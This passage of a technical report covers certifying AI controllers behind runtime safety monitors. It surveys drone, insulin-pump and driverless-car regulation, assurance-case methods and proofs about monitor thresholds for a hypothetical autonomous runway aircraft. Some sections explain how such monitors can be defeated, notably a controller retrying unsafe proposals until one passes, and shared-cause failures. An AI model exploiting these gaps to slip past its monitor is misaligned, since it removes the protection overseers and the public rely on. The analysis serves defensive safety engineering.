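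Up to SAIL II, the authority that issues the operating authorisation may accept the applicant's own declaration, with the test records kept available for inspection. In its replies to comments on the draft, EASA said that a declaration route was urgently needed at this level, and that it would not verify the design itself unless the national authority decided otherwise. At higher grades, applicants submit a verification programme and have to agree their methods with EASA, according to its *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS*. Once the drone is flying, the operator records flight hours, activations and failures, and must report to the authority if termination fails more often than the target allows.

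### ALAADy and the limits of flight termination

ALAADy (Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery), a research project at the German Aerospace Center, applied this reasoning to larger aircraft. It studied unmanned aircraft that would carry about a tonne of cargo low over thinly populated land, and used a converted gyroplane of about 450 kilograms as a demonstrator. The intended safety case relied on the operation being low-risk, so the aircraft would not need the level of evidence required for an airliner.

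Nagarajan and colleagues, one of whom works at the same centre, describe a monitoring arrangement that fits such an operation. The monitor checks whether the whole aircraft stays within limits on area, altitude, speed or flight time. It doesn't examine the autopilot or restrict what it does within those limits. These are the limits assumed in the risk assessment, so the monitor enforces the conditions on which the authorisation depends.

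EASA's simple route would be a poor fit for the gyroplane. EASA recommends it for drones up to 3 metres across and lets an authority accept larger ones if their kinetic energy or speed is low enough, typically below 34 kilojoules or 35 metres per second. A 450-kilogram gyroplane exceeds 34 kilojoules at about 12 metres per second, well below its normal cruising speed. It might qualify on speed alone, but its kinetic energy would give a certifier good reason to hesitate.

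The buffer is also harder to calculate. EASA adds the distance flown in the three seconds before termination takes effect to the distance travelled afterwards. For rotorcraft, the applicant may work out the second distance as a ballistic fall, as a glide at 9 degrees, or from tests. A gyroplane flying at 30 metres per second, 150 metres above the ground, covers 90 metres before termination takes effect. If it then fell ballistically, it would travel another 166 metres and need a buffer of roughly 260 metres. But a gyroplane's rotor turns freely in the airflow, so the aircraft glides when the engine is cut. At 9 degrees it would glide 947 metres, which makes the buffer more than a kilometre wide. The applicant may use the ballistic calculation, but it would badly underestimate the distance unless the termination system also disabled the rotor.

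A kilometre of thinly populated land on each side of the route may be easy to find in farming country but impossible near a city. Even if the termination system works perfectly, the aircraft comes down somewhere, and the operation is tolerable only because few people are likely to be there.

### Insulin controllers

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller that calculates doses, usually for someone with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can make the person lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

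In December 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Tandem's Control-IQ, the first controller of a new class designed to work with separately cleared sensors and pumps. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) wrote the conditions into regulation as 21 CFR 862.1356. Makers of later controllers can reach the market by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, provided that they meet these conditions. The FDA asks for:

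- clinical data from the intended users in realistic situations, with data for each type of insulin or a clinical reason for leaving one out
- a study showing that intended users can operate the device safely
- specifications for the connected sensor and pump, which must normally be of types the FDA has cleared
- test results showing that the system handles and logs commands, malfunctions and blockages properly when communication fails
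- an analysis tracing each hazard to a control that the maker has validated in the final design
- a stored record of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.

FDA reviewers check this evidence before the product goes on sale. The regulation sets no numerical failure rate, and much of it depends on what the agency judges "appropriate". The FDA can also require data collection after approval to look for rare harms, which a clinical trial would probably miss. A trial of 200 people lasting six months provides 100 patient-years of data, so an event that happens once in 1,000 patient-years would most likely not occur in it.

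The regulation doesn't require a separate safety monitor. The FDA lists latent software flaws as one of twelve risks, and the maker must address them by validating the software, the communication links and the risk controls. The controller must also keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified range, and the maker must show that therapy stays safe when a connection drops and when it returns. Insulin controllers belong to a broader class, physiologic closed-loop control devices, which adjust treatment using measurements of the patient. The FDA's 2023 guidance on that class is non-binding, but these duties bind makers of insulin controllers because they are in the regulation itself.

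After 20 minutes without sensor data, the Omnipod 5, a tubeless insulin pump, switches to a limited mode that delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, according to the clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, a medical software consultancy. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. The fallback is close to ordinary pump treatment, with which doctors have long experience. But if glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre each minute, it drops from 110 to 70, the usual threshold for low blood sugar, during those 20 minutes. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the controller delivers while it waits, as well as what it does afterwards.

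The fallback also cannot remove insulin that the pump has already delivered, which may keep lowering glucose for hours. In runtime assurance terms, a person with too much insulin in the body may be outside the recoverable set even if the pump stops at once. The person can still eat sugar, and most episodes leave time for it. When the FDA authorised the first controller, it warned that an incorrect calculation or delayed delivery "can still occur", as MobiHealthNews reported.

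One product type in this class, the "insulin suspend" controller, is much like a standalone monitor. FDA's *Product Classification* defines it as a controller that pauses and resumes delivery based on specified thresholds and glucose readings. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) cleared Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software under the same regulation as controllers that calculate doses. FDA still requires clinical evidence for a dosing algorithm that has a suspend function behind it.

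The classification does not separate learned controllers from conventional algorithms, and there is no official count of each. The best-known products appear to be conventional, judging by their makers' descriptions. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 both predict glucose with mathematical models, and Omnipod 5 also adapts to the user's insulin history. The FDA cleared a version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm in December 2025 (FDA, 2025). Clearances like this show that regulators will accept automatic dosing, but they are weak evidence of how regulators would treat a neural network.

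### Driverless vehicles

The rules for road vehicles are much newer. A United Nations forum on vehicle regulation voted for UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving systems, on 24 June 2026. It was still not in force in early December, so no approval could yet be granted under it. The United Nations (2026) formally notified the countries concerned on 30 July, and the regulation counts as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. There are 62 parties, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so it would take 13 objections to block it. That is unlikely, since everyone who took part in the June vote supported it, and officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

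A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, covers countries outside the first agreement, such as the United States, Canada and China. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that each of these countries must write it into national law before it binds anyone, and that manufacturers in Canada certify their own compliance. Under Regulation No. 185, by contrast, an authority approves the vehicle before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval.

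The manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It does so with a safety case, a structured argument supported by simulation, track tests and driving on real roads. It must also run an audited safety management system, the processes it uses to find and control hazards from design to retirement. Vehicles must store data about their automated driving, and manufacturers must report serious events promptly and safety performance every year. Sandhu and colleagues add that the framework assumes the software will not learn while driving. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft did not rely on explicit performance metrics.

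Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The European Union had already used similar reasoning in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. Because the systems are so complex, those rules supplement tests with manufacturers' documentation and a safety management system. The reviewer gets more evidence than track tests could provide, but also has to make more judgments. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the human-driver standard and treats no single method as better than the others.

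The fallback is a manoeuvre that ends in what the regulation calls a mitigated risk condition, normally a stopped vehicle. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* distinguishes systems that first ask a person to take over from those designed to manage without one. In both, the vehicle must reach the safer condition by itself if nobody responds. Sandhu and colleagues list safe fallback manoeuvres among the main requirements, but not an independent monitor or separately verified software to carry them out, so one large network could both drive the car and decide how to stop it.

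In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan proposes considering extra requirements for such end-to-end systems, whose decisions are hard to reproduce or trace after an accident. In another, the United Kingdom points out that some requirements have no matching assessment provision, so the authority has no instructions for checking them. Workshops on applying the rules began in October, and a guidance document went to the forum's November session (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

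The reporting rules also have a gap in what counts as a failed fallback. Manufacturers must report a vehicle that fails to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needs to. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on these rules, notes that they do not require a report when the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. Either can hurt people, as in the 2023 Cruise crash, where a car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

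### What each regulator relied on

| Regime | Evidence about the controller | Who checks | What else limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone containment at SAIL II | None for containment beyond an assumed rate of lost control | The applicant declares; the authority may inspect | Few people below; usually a small aircraft |
| Insulin controllers | Clinical data, user studies and software validation | FDA reviewers | Glucose changes slowly; the user can intervene |
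| UN Regulation No. 185 | Safety case with simulation, track and road tests | The approval authority, with an audit of the manufacturer | The vehicle can usually stop |

Drone containment is the best precedent for the architecture, because EASA accepts a segregated safeguard in place of evidence about the autopilot's software. By EASA's calculation, the termination system reduces the escape rate by a factor of 100. Terrain also lowers the risk of a death. If, hypothetically, one escape in 1,000 killed somebody, an escape rate of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour would mean one death in 100 million flight hours. Terrain doesn't reduce the risk in this way for an aircraft with passengers, because the people at risk are on board. With the same autopilot and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the aircraft's safeguard would have to be 10,000 times more reliable than the target for drone termination.

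Under the insulin rules, the FDA wants most of its evidence about the controller, so a maker can't properly cite them as a reason to leave out evidence about a network. The practice of trying the controller under supervision might carry over to other systems. For the runway aircraft, that could mean many hours of slow taxiing with a person ready to brake. Nagarajan and colleagues mention earlier research on light-aircraft autopilots in which the untrusted function earned partial credit for whatever development evidence it had, and trial results could perhaps earn credit in the same way. However, supervised trials would reveal only fairly common failures, and they depend on a person having time to correct the controller's errors.

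The road standard is a comparison with human drivers, so it is less demanding than aviation's target. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles. At 30 miles an hour, that is about four deaths in 10 million hours of driving, or 400 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for one catastrophic failure condition. A careful driver is safer than average, but probably not 400 times safer. The audit of the management system is easier to transfer to aviation, which already examines makers' processes, but a sound process can still miss a particular hazard.

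Stopping is also less reliably safe for the runway aircraft than for most cars. If the monitor halts it on a runway in use, it may be in the path of an aircraft about to land. The maker's records would still show the safeguard working perfectly if they counted any completed stop as a success. A certifier should ask where the halts occurred, how long the aircraft blocked the runway and who warned the control tower.

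## How the safety argument is built

Test reports alone cannot show a certifier that the runway aircraft is safe. One report may record that the monitor caught 995 of 1,000 simulated drifts towards the edge, and another that the brakes met their specification on wet concrete. Someone still has to explain why the simulated drifts resemble real ones, why five misses are tolerable, and why the two results together mean that the aircraft will stay on the runway. The maker writes this explanation in an assurance case so that other people can check it. *Understanding* (Bloomfield, 2026) uses a definition that requires "a convincing and valid argument", backed by documented evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a particular use and setting.

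### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

The maker starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Context defines what a claim means, such as which runways and speeds it covers. A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient.

Engineers usually draw the safety argument as a diagram in one of two notations. In goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, claims are "goals", reasoning steps are "strategies" and items of evidence are "solutions", with context attached at the side. *ACCESS* (2024), a method for developing safety-critical systems around their assurance cases, uses this notation in a case for an underwater vehicle. One solution in that case is a check that software repeats during the mission with current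 sensor readings, so a sensor fault can undermine the case while the vehicle is running.

The other notation is claims, arguments, evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used it at Adelard, a London safety consultancy, in templates for the UK defence laboratory Dstl. The templates allow five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, replacing it with an equivalent one, making it more precise, calculating or proving it, and attaching evidence. Each step needs a side claim that justifies it. For instance, the maker might replace "the aircraft stays on the runway" with "the aircraft stays within 10 metres of the centreline". The side claim is that the runway extends far enough on both sides of the centreline along its whole length. This is easy to check, but a reviewer might not think to ask about it unless it was written down.

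Adelard's team distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log of the monitor triggering too late. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as a simulator whose brakes are stronger than the real ones. A late trigger requires changing the design or narrowing the claim, whereas a poor simulator may require only better evidence.

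Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby have built these ideas into a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that each argument should rest on an established theory, critics should challenge it, and the finished case should be indefeasible, meaning roughly that no credible remaining doubt could overturn its conclusion. The method also offers ways to calculate confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks, but describes the resulting figures as more useful for comparing cases than as absolute probabilities. It also cites a survey of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence, so a certifier can't assume that an applicant's engineers know it.

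A structured argument does not guarantee that anyone understands the system. Bloomfield warns that assurance can turn into producing documents, and that software that drafts safety cases may make this worse. People tend to think they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield proposes that each participant write a personal statement of what they understand, which others can challenge. He describes this as work in progress, and experiments are needed to test whether reviewers catch bad arguments.

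### The argument for the runway aircraft

In its general form, given in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), the top claim is that the system achieves what its makers intended without unacceptable risk, within its defined scope and throughout its life. For the runway aircraft, the safety part might read: "While taxiing at up to 25 knots on the listed runways, by day or night and without ice, the aircraft leaves the runway less than once in a billion hours." That rate assumes that the hazard assessment classes leaving the runway as catastrophic. Eight claims support the top claim.

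| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The maker has identified the hazards | A hazard assessment that takes each function, failure and phase of operation in turn |
| The recoverable set is correct | A braking model, friction measurements and a proof based on them |
| The monitor triggers in time | Measured sensor errors and delays; tests with deliberately bad steering |
| The switch works | Conventional software evidence, injected faults and regular checks |
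| The fallback keeps the aircraft safe | Brake tests; airport procedures for a stopped aircraft |
| The AI controller cannot corrupt the safeguard | Separate processors, memory, power and sensors; analysis of anything they still share |
| Demands are rare enough | Simulated and supervised taxiing; evidence about the training data |
| The aircraft operates only in the stated conditions | Runway inspections, operating limits and automatic checks |

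Each claim has a defeater that the maker should expect the certifier to raise.

The list of hazards may omit some that arise without any component failing. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many major accidents to unexpected interactions between components that each met their requirements, and to analysts who defined the system too narrowly. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency crews, a hazard that an analyst who considered only collisions would have missed.

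**Recoverable set.** A proof about braking can be valid but assume the wrong runway conditions. In the earlier example, the aircraft slows by 1 metre per second every second in the wet, and the monitor triggers 5 metres from the centreline. If standing water over rubber deposits halves the braking again, the aircraft needs 179 metres to stop instead of 96. At a heading error of 3 degrees, it drifts a further 9.4 metres and stops 14.4 metres from the centreline, outside its 10-metre limit.

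**Monitor.** Two states may look the same to the monitor but need different decisions. An aircraft 6 metres from the centreline can safely continue on a dry runway, where the threshold is 7.2 metres, but must already have started braking on a wet one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit for such cases:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

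Here *α* is the chance of allowing an unsafe action in one state and *β* is the chance of refusing a safe one in the other. The last term, *δ*, measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the monitor has no information about friction, *δ* is 0, and keeping *α* at one in 10,000 means stopping the aircraft in at least 99.99 per cent of the dry cases at that offset. Better software cannot remove this trade-off, so the maker has to either measure friction or accept the needless stops.

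**Switch.** A fault in the switch can stay hidden until the next test, as with the drone's termination system. With one fault every 100,000 hours on average and a test every 100 hours, the switch fails on about one demand in 2,000. Testing every two hours would reduce this to one in 100,000.

When the fallback is to brake to a halt, the safety argument needs evidence about the danger of stopping on a runway in use, which brake tests don't cover. Some of that evidence has to come from the airport and the control tower, which the maker doesn't control.

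**Separation.** The safeguard may share something with the AI controller that the analysis missed, such as a power supply or image-processing software. Wan and colleagues also identify a failure that physical separation doesn't prevent. Suppose a monitor checks each proposed action separately and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe ones. If the controller can keep proposing unsafe alternatives until one passes, and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor accepts one rises to 40 per cent after 10 attempts and 92 per cent after 50. The controller doesn't have to be malicious, since many planners routinely retry. The remedy is for the monitor to define a set of permitted actions and for the maker to bound the chance that this set contains any unsafe one. The controller must also have no other route to the steering. A monitor that tracks only the aircraft's position avoids the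 retry problem because it doesn't judge proposals.

**Demand rate.** An average rate can hide the conditions in which the network performs badly. If the network creates one demand on the monitor per 100,000 hours by day but one per 1,000 hours at night, and a tenth of taxiing is at night, the overall rate is about 11 times the daytime rate. A maker that tested mostly by day would claim far too low a rate.

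**Conditions of use.** Ice can form after the last runway inspection. The maker could reduce this risk by having the aircraft brake briefly at low speed and measure how quickly it slows before it is allowed to go faster. This check would still miss an icy patch further along the runway.

The maker then has to show that the eight claims together are enough. Suppose demands arise at 10⁻⁵ per hour, and that on each demand the monitor fails with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, the fallback with 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the switch with 1 × 10⁻⁵. The accident rate from these causes is about

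10⁻⁵ × (4 + 3 + 1) × 10⁻⁵ = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

That leaves 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or one accident in 5 billion hours, for everything else: common-cause failures, overlooked hazards and operation outside the stated conditions. No test could demonstrate a rate this low, so the maker must show from the design that these events cannot happen or cannot take the aircraft off the runway. A maker that only multiplies the demand rate by the safeguard's failure rate is assuming that these events never cause an accident.

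### Adelard's template for a safety monitor

Adelard's 2021 template has fewer branches. Its example is a sensor that uses machine learning, and the top claim is that the sensor and its monitor together have some required safety property. It rests on claims about the sensor itself, the "guards" that detect trouble, and the recovery actions. Bloomfield and colleagues say this structure is unremarkable. The difficult part is the side claim that the sensor, guards and recovery actions together provide the property.

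The template divides guards by what they monitor. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the learned component performs badly, such as poor light. A health guard checks for signs of trouble inside the component, and a behaviour guard compares the component's inputs and outputs with fixed limits. In the Collins Aerospace design for the runway aircraft, the check that compares camera images with the training data is an environment guard, while the satellite position check is closest to a behaviour guard.

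Bloomfield and colleagues show why evidence for one type does not carry over to another. A developer can train a network to report its own confidence, *c*, by scoring the mixture *cP* + (1 − *c*)*T*, where *P* is the network's prediction and *T* is the true value, and adding a penalty for low confidence. Lowering *c* replaces more of the prediction with the right answer but increases the penalty, so the network learns to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. This can reveal unfamiliar surroundings. But *c* is not a probability, so the developer has to find a safe threshold by testing and find it again whenever the network changes.

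Another method makes small changes to the most influential parts of the input and counts how often the network's answer stays the same. This can expose an unstable prediction, but it does not work as an environment guard, because a network can give the same wrong answer to many versions of an unfamiliar image.

The most useful part of the template for a certifier is its list of defeaters, which the team drew from workshops with outside experts. They include a guard so sensitive that its interventions endanger the wider system, tests that miss part of the safe region, and a sensor and guard that perform poorly in the same situations. The team illustrates the last problem with five sensors that are each right 90 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right 99.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but if the same object is missing from all their training data, they may all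 miss it, and then the vote doesn't help. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the guard a different type of input and a separate computer, or allowing for some dependence in the calculation.

A learned component's steering output can also change sharply after a tiny change in its input, and a guard won't react if both outputs are within the limits. The runway aircraft could weave from side to side without ever crossing the guard's threshold. That may be safe for a single aircraft at taxiing speed, but the maker would need to say so and provide evidence.

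Compared with the worked argument, the monitor template includes little about how often the sensor creates demands, which Adelard treats separately, and it leaves out what happens as the monitor goes out of date. An applicant who filled in only this template would still have most of the probability calculation to do.

### Overarching Properties and a level A network

The FAA and NASA are considering a different basis for approving software that existing guidance doesn't fit. It consists of three Overarching Properties:

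- **Intent:** the stated behaviour correctly and completely captures what people want from the product.
- **Correctness:** the product does what its makers stated, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the stated behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Researchers from several General Electric companies applied them to a hypothetical landing system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, the FAA-sponsored report of July 2026. After touchdown, the system would line the aircraft up with the runway centre, for example if the pilot is incapacitated. The team assumed that a failure could be catastrophic and assigned the system to level A.

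Cameras on the nose and both wings each feed a separate perception unit. Each unit first filters out images unlike those the network was trained for. A small neural network then estimates the cross-track position and heading, the same two quantities as in the taxiing example. A flight management system compares the three sets of estimates and sends a correction to the autopilot.

The team used a public model and data from a flight simulator for the network. The images came from one camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna on a single runway. The model's creators had shrunk each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels to make the network easier to analyse. They trained one network for each lighting condition and another on all 179,327 training images. The table gives the average squared error for position and heading combined, measured on separate test images. Lower values are better.

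| Trained on | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The combined network, trained on all the lighting conditions, did better at night than the one trained only on night images. Its night error was still four to six times its error in the other conditions, even though its training data included tens of thousands of night images. A certifier should therefore want a demand rate for each lighting condition. These losses can't provide one because they mix distance with angle and average over all the images. A small average can hide the few large errors that make the aircraft leave the runway.

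Innocuity was the hardest to show, because nobody can trace the parts of a network to requirements. The GE team instead asks the applicant to identify every way the component could contribute to an unacceptable effect and to write a requirement that addresses each one.

Some of those requirements cannot apply to the component itself, because nothing inside the unit could detect that the network had misread an ordinary image. The team therefore changed its argument so that downstream components can handle such failures. In the example, the flight management system must announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. Engineers would verify that system separately and could use existing standards to do so.

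This resembles a safety monitor but is weaker than the one in the Collins design. No announcement follows if two or all three networks agree on a wrong estimate, which could happen if darkness misleads them in the same way. The delay before an announcement depends on the cycle rate. At 60 knots, the aircraft travels about 31 metres in ten cycles at ten cycles a second, and more than 300 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the training images. The fully autonomous version also has no pilot to hear the announcement, so another component has to act on it. The team chose redundancy as a simple illustration and says that other solutions exist. An independent position source with its own authority to brake would remove much of this weakness.

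The argument also depends on a complete list of failure conditions. If the applicant has identified every failure condition and a requirement covers each, no part of the network can cause an unacceptable effect. But the team says in a footnote that completeness is hard to prove mathematically for such systems in real environments, and that its own list is only representative. For a level A system, this is a serious undercutting defeater, because the conclusion about innocuity fails if even one dangerous condition is missing. A safeguard that monitors the aircraft's position is less vulnerable to this problem, because it can detect a drift without anyone having predicted the cause.

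The report is best read as a list of premises an applicant would have to prove, with engineers left to choose the evidence. It also gives some practical advice, such as keeping the data used for the final check away from the people who train the network. Its open questions include how to assign a probability to a network's failures and how to test whether a dataset represents the operating conditions. A certifier would need answers to both before accepting a level A claim that relied on the network.

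### How much to trust the network

Bloomfield and Rushby favor a "dependability" perspective, in which engineers surround the AI component with simpler, well-understood equipment and assume as little as possible about the component itself. They contrast this with a "trustworthiness" perspective, in which developers seek assurance from training, testing and restricting the AI. Testing alone can't establish the failure rates that critical systems need, they argue, so engineers must also understand how the system works and why it is unlikely to contain faults, but nobody has that understanding of a large trained network.

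In the two-page position paper *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) present a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI". They urge governments to require or encourage external monitoring, diverse components, partitioning and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses. They report no experiment and base their case on how engineers have made other critical systems safe.

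The approach works best when the guard needs no AI of its own. In their 2024 report, Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded" and give the example of an unmanned aircraft that conventional navigation keeps inside a permitted area. The runway aircraft is assuredly guarded against leaving the runway, because satellite navigation can detect the drift and ordinary brakes can stop the aircraft. This doesn't extend to collisions with a vehicle that has strayed onto the runway, because the guard might need a learned vision system to see the vehicle early enough, and that system would raise the same doubts as the controller.

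Simple collision detectors avoid that problem but miss many hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking gave some protection against rear-end crashes but none against side-on crashes at intersections. Sometimes the maker can change the operating conditions instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own isolated track, and an airport could similarly close the runway to other traffic while the aircraft taxis.

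Other specialists focus on evidence about the learned component itself, which the dependability view tries to do without. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform the FAA, lists what an applicant should show about the component. The data should be representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and the model should cope with new inputs and disturbances. The applicant should show that the model performs as required during development, after training, and after converting it into the program that will run on the aircraft. The report leaves open how much of this evidence is enough for a given level of criticality, which is what a certifier most needs to know.

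Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the two perspectives lie on a spectrum, according to how much credit a maker claims for the AI component. In practice, the perspectives differ on whether evidence about a network can support a numerical failure rate, which depends on how low the rate has to be. On Bloomfield and Rushby's rough scale, a failure rate of 10⁻³ needs weak assurance, 10⁻⁶ modest and 10⁻⁹ strong. Without a safeguard, the runway network would need strong assurance. With the safeguard from the earlier example, which fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, the requirement relaxes to 10⁻⁵ demands per hour, which needs assurance somewhere between weak and modest. Data records and supervised taxiing might plausibly support that.

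In principle, the safety argument need not rely on the network. Wan and colleagues prove a safety bound that holds whatever the controller does, even if someone swaps in a hostile one partway through. The bound is the risk that the monitor permits something unsafe, summed over every decision, plus the remaining risk in the fallback's design. At ten decisions a second, or 36,000 an hour, a maker that divided an hourly limit of 10⁻⁹ equally among them would have to keep the risk per decision below 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the monitor's calculation is deterministic, all the statistical risk lies in the estimate of the aircraft's state, and the maker may be able to bound that error for a whole flight at once. Either way, the sensors would have to be extraordinarily good, so modest evidence that the network seldom errs is probably easier to obtain.

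Extra safeguards don't let the maker keep lowering the standard for the network. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several layers, with a conventional guard behind any guard that uses AI, but Fenn and colleagues say a design can take assurance credit for this arrangement only once. For example, putting one safeguard around the camera system and another around the whole aircraft may well make accidents rarer, but the maker can't use the second to reduce the network's required level again.

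## What can be proved about the monitor, switch and fallback

Several claims in the runway argument concern distances, speeds and delays, so the maker can prove them mathematically instead of counting test runs. A proof can cover every situation that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought to test, and it requires almost no information about the neural network. However, each assumption about the aircraft, its sensors and its computers needs separate evidence.

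### The theorem

A certifier wants proof that the aircraft stays safe whatever the AI controller does, as long as the aircraft starts in the recoverable set and the monitor always hands control to the fallback before the aircraft leaves that set. To prove this, the maker defines three sets of states, each inside the one before. A state here consists of the aircraft's offset from the centreline, its heading and its speed.

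- The safe set *S* contains every state that the safety requirement allows, such as being within 10 metres of the centreline.
- The recoverable set *R* contains the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft in *S* forever, under every disturbance the maker has allowed for.
- The permitted set *P* contains the states from which the AI controller cannot take the aircraft out of *R* before the monitor's next check, or during the time the switch then needs to act.

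At each check, the monitor leaves the AI controller in charge if the aircraft is in *P* and otherwise commands the fallback. The trigger threshold is the edge of *P*.

The proof is an induction over the checks. *P* is defined so that an aircraft in *P* at one check will still be in *R* at the next check and until a switch made at that check is complete. If the aircraft is in *P* at the next check, the same reasoning applies. If not, the fallback takes over while the aircraft is still in *R*, and the aircraft then remains in *S* by the definition of *R*. An aircraft parked on the centreline is in *P*, which gives the induction its base case, so the argument holds at every check.

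Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots that uses this pattern. Its monitor checks at fixed intervals whether the robot could break its safety rule before the next check. The monitor returns control to the untrusted controller only once the robot is well inside the safe region. They assume that the robot's position estimates are accurate within known bounds, and in their drone example they also assume fixed obstacles and no wind.

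### A threshold for the runway aircraft

Suppose the aircraft taxis faster than in the earlier examples, at 20 metres per second (39 knots), and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. Its heading error stays at 3 degrees, detection and switching take 0.4 seconds, the brakes slow it by 3 metres per second every second, and the measured position may be wrong by 1 metre. The sideways drift is then

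during the delay: 20 × 0.4 × sin 3° = 0.4 metres

while braking: 20² ÷ (2 × 3) × sin 3° = 3.5 metres.

At this speed and heading, the recoverable set ends 6.5 metres from the centreline. The monitor must therefore trigger when the measured offset reaches 10 − 1 − 0.4 − 3.5 = 5.1 metres.

The next table shows the worst case if the monitor keeps its 5.1-metre threshold but one assumption turns out to be wrong.

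| What is really true | Where the aircraft stops | Threshold it needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 10.0 m | 5.1 m |
| Delay of 1.4 seconds | 11.0 m | 4.0 m |
| Position wrong by 3 metres | 12.0 m | 3.1 m |
| Speed of 25 metres per second | 12.1 m | 3.0 m |
| Network steers outwards at 5 degrees per second during the delay | 12.5 m | 2.6 m |
| Half the braking | 13.5 m | 1.6 m |
| Heading error of 6 degrees | 13.9 m | 1.2 m |

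An extra second of delay adds 1 metre to the stopping distance, while losing half the braking adds 3.5 metres. A certifier with limited time should therefore examine the friction data more closely than the processor's speed.

The calculation in the steering row has a flaw. The theorem is supposed to hold whatever the AI controller does, but the network still controls the steering for 0.4 seconds after the aircraft crosses the threshold. By assuming that the heading error stays at 3 degrees during this delay, the maker relies on the untrusted network to steer well. The maker can repair the proof by limiting the steering rate with trusted equipment and then using the worst heading the network could reach during the delay.

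The 0.4 seconds must also include any time the monitor spends confirming a fault. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues note in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that designers have to allow time for confirmation as well as reaction, since a monitor should avoid triggering needlessly. Waiting for two further readings at ten readings a second would add 0.2 seconds and another 0.2 metres of drift.

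### Reachability analysis

The runway sets are easy to work out by hand because the aircraft brakes in a straight line. With crosswinds, uneven brakes or steering during the stop, engineers need software. In reachability analysis, a program starts from a set of possible states and computes a region certain to contain every state that could follow. If the heading error is between 2 and 4 degrees, for example, the drift while braking from 20 metres per second is between 2.3 and 4.7 metres. For complicated motion, the program usually computes a region somewhat larger than the true one. If the larger region fits inside the safe set, the proof holds. If it doesn't, the aircraft may still be safe, so the approximation makes the monitor more cautious.

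The analysis can also work backwards from an accident. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu issues advice to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to carry on. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a very large table, which researchers later compressed into 45 small neural networks. Bak and Tran generously assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder flying straight. They started with every state in which the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude, then worked back one second at a time to see whether the networks' advice could lead there.

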